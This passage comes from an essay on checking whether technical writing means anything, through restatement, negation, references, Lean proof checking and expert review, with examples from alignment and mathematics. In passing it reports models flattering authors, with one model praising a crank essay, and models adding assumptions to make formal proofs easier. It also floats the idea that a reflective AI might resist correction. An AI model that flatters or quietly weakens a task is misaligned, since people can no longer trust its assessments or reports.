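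1. What does it say in plain words, without its special terms?
2. What would change if it said the opposite?
3. What observation would it rule out?
4. What does it say about one particular case?

Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments give the first question some support. The case for the other three rests on reasoning, not on experiments.

A second test is to ask whether adding "not" to a text would change what a reader expects. This adapts Cohen's suggestion that a reader has grasped no claim if the negated text is exactly as plausible. Comparing expectations is safer than comparing plausibility, because "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is exactly as plausible as its negation, yet both are clear.

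Here is an invented paragraph on AI alignment. "Corrigibility" is a real term for an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

> Oversight fails when an agent's latent preference geometry decouples from the evaluative horizon of its supervisors. Iterated reflection closes this gap by dissipating normative tension across scales, so that corrigibility becomes the system's lowest-energy state. Raising semantic curvature accelerates the process, whereas behavioural training alone leaves the deeper geometry unresolved.

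The first sentence has too many plain versions. The supervisors' "evaluative horizon" could be what they value, what they are able to judge, or how far ahead they look, and nothing in the paragraph shows which is meant. In the second sentence, a reader can work out the claim that an AI system will accept correction if it reflects for long enough, but the reason given, "dissipating normative tension across scales", has no obvious plain version.

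The opposite claim, that longer reflection makes a system resist correction, is different and quite plausible, since a system that thinks more about its goals may find more reasons to protect them. The paragraph offers no argument against it. In the last sentence, replacing "raising" with "lowering" wouldn't change what a reader expects, because nobody has defined semantic curvature.

The paragraph also rules nothing out. If a system reflected for a long time and still refused correction, the paragraph's author could reply that the deeper geometry remained unresolved. The paragraph gives no way to find the preference geometry of, for example, a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users, or to tell whether the chatbot's semantic curvature is high or low. It makes one definite claim, without support, and the terms surrounding that claim add nothing to it.

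### A hard passage that makes sense

Alignment research also contains text that is harder to read but means something. Researchers who study the natural abstraction hypothesis, for example, look for *natural latents*. A natural latent is a summary that accounts for everything two observations have in common and that either observation almost determines. The main result of Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a LessWrong post, is roughly this:

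> There is a constant C such that, for any two finite random variables X and Y, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies
> I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]
> for every latent variable V.

H(Γ|X) and I(X;Y|V) are standard quantities measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Γ|X) is how uncertain Γ remains once X is known. I(X;Y|V) is how much X still reveals about Y once V is known. In plain words, if some hidden summary does this job well, then a summary computed exactly from the observations also does it, with a total error at most C times as large.

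The opposite of the theorem would be that no constant C works for every pair of variables, which a mathematician could try to prove. A stronger version of the theorem, which limits one of the errors separately, is false, and a commenter posted a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 had found. Commenters also proved that C can be less than 7, so the theorem rules out any pair of variables for which every exact summary is seven times worse than some hidden one.

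Let X and Y be two reports of a hidden coin toss, each independently wrong 5.3% of the time, so that they agree about 90% of the time. If V is the toss, the first term is 0 because the reports have nothing else in common. Each report adds 0.171 bits of information about the toss once the other is known, so the total error is 0.342 bits. Now let Γ be the report X. The first two terms are 0, but someone who knows only Y is still uncertain about X by 0.469 bits. This total is about 1.4 times the total for V, well within the limit of 7.

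A newcomer may need an afternoon to follow this, but can look up every symbol and repeat the calculation.

The four questions can still mislead. A reader may be unable to restate a sound passage because they don't know the field. Definitions and moral judgements can be sound without ruling out any observation, and a new idea may not yet have a worked example. An essay can also be empty even when each sentence is clear, so a reader should ask what supports each conclusion. Readers should write the restatement themselves, because a language model can produce a fluent one for almost anything.

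### Checks that don't rely on impressions

People who are bad at spotting nonsense often think they are good at it. The University of Waterloo's *Illuminating human bias and our ability to be misled* calls this a "B.S. blind spot". Some checks avoid this problem because they depend less on the reader's judgement.

The easiest check is to open the most important references and see whether they support the sentences that cite them. A claim about software is also easy to test, because a reader can run the code. A commenter on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* points out that anyone who claims a faster sorting algorithm can time it. The same commenter once believed they had solved P versus NP, an open problem about whether certain hard puzzles have fast solutions. They had found a way to turn hard puzzles into easy ones, but turning the solutions back was as hard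 as the original problem. Trying to solve one puzzle from start to finish could have revealed this.

Experts can find faults that no quick test would reveal. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. They withdrew it after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step, as Scott Aaronson explains in an update to his blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

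When an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026, readers could also rely on checks by others. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because the proof checker Lean had certified it and experts had understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition of the proof.

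### What a proof checker can and can't establish

In Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that the theorem and its definitions match the intended claim, and that the proof adds no unusual assumptions.

This makes it possible to trust proofs that nobody could check by eye. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second without stopping would take about 200 days.

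A proof checker also helps readers avoid rejecting good work because of its bad prose or references. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. The proof had a certificate from Lean, a proof checker. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and found its citations often irrelevant.

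The formal statement may still differ from the intended one. A commenter extending Lorell's theorem to more than two variables noticed that their proof covered a weaker kind of natural latent than they had meant. Another had seen models add assumptions to make the task easier. There is better evidence that the formal statement of Lorell's own theorem matches the intended one, because someone else had independently written a formal version without AI, and the same proof worked for it with small adjustments.

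Lean also can't check whether a theorem describes anything real. An author could define "emotional mass" as a number, put it into Newton's formula for gravity and prove that doubling it doubles the attraction between memories. Lean would accept the proof because the arithmetic is correct, even though the proof contains no information about memories.

Lean also can't show that a theorem matters. A commenter who had worked on Lorell's problem did not think it especially important for research on natural abstractions. People can also misread an important theorem. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the result covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs. A quantum computer can't answer these with exponentially fewer looks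 at the input than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson adds that the result does not affect Shor's algorithm, the best-known example of a quantum speed-up.

### A reality check for supposed breakthroughs

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* offers three steps for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help.

In the first step, the user gives the idea to a leading model with no memory of their earlier conversations and asks for a critical analysis. The suggested prompt doesn't say who wrote the idea, because models tend to flatter authors. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before seeing it. In the second step, the user states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could disprove it, registers the prediction publicly and runs the experiment. In the third, the user writes the shortest, clearest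 version of the idea they can, links to the evidence and asks other people for feedback.

Commenters objected to the first step because models can still flatter. One tried the prompt on a crank-style essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. The reality check's author later planned to stop recommending Gemini. These models are now old, but newer ones would need testing on both good and bad ideas before anyone could rely on their verdicts.

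The second step would exclude much real science. One commenter's examples are observational studies, new equipment, and simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. The commenter would rather ask whether people know the current state of the field and have worked to make their idea useful to other scientists. The essay's author largely agrees, but fears that people with a worthless theory would think any exception applied to them. Many such theories contain far more basic mistakes, such as adding quantities with different units.

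Other commenters said that a correct and new result may still be worthless. For example, "There are 20 people in this classroom" may be new to the scientific literature, and anyone can test it by counting. The author left importance out of the steps because it is harder to judge objectively. The steps are therefore better at catching ideas that make no testable claim than at finding ideas worth pursuing.

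### Choosing a check

The checks differ in cost, in the evidence for them and in the good work they might wrongly reject.

| Check | Cost | Evidence that it works | Good work it might reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating or explaining in plain words | Minutes | Experiments, with mixed results for technical text | Work in a field the reader doesn't know |
| Trying the opposite | Seconds | Reasoning only | Clear claims whose consequences the reader can't see |
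| Asking what it rules out | Minutes | Reasoning only | Definitions, moral arguments, early ideas |
| Working through a case | Minutes to hours | Reasoning only | General results with no simple example |
| Opening the references | Minutes each | Shows directly whether the source supports the claim | Sound work with careless citations |
| Running the code | Minutes to days | Direct, for claims about what the code does | Work that needs data or equipment the reader lacks |
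| Asking an expert | Hours of a specialist's time | A long record in science, with known failures | Unfamiliar approaches |
| Using a proof checker | Often high, though models now do much of the work | Very strong, for the formal statement | Correct proofs that nobody has formalised |
| Asking a new model | Minutes | Weak for judging whole arguments | Depends on the model |
| Using an AI-text detector | Seconds | Good for origin, with the best detectors; little for content | Sound work written or edited with a model |

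It usually makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 manuscripts are sound and that an expert needs two hours for each, or 200 hours in total. If a reader first spends five minutes trying to restate each one, and this removes 70 of the empty manuscripts and one of the sound ones, the expert has only 29 left. Their combined time is about 66 hours, but one sound manuscript is wrongly rejected.

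A reader who doesn't know the field might be unable to restate the idea of a sound manuscript in their own words, so it is better for them to ask the author for a worked example than to reject the manuscript. Asking takes one message, and an author who understands the idea can often answer in a paragraph.
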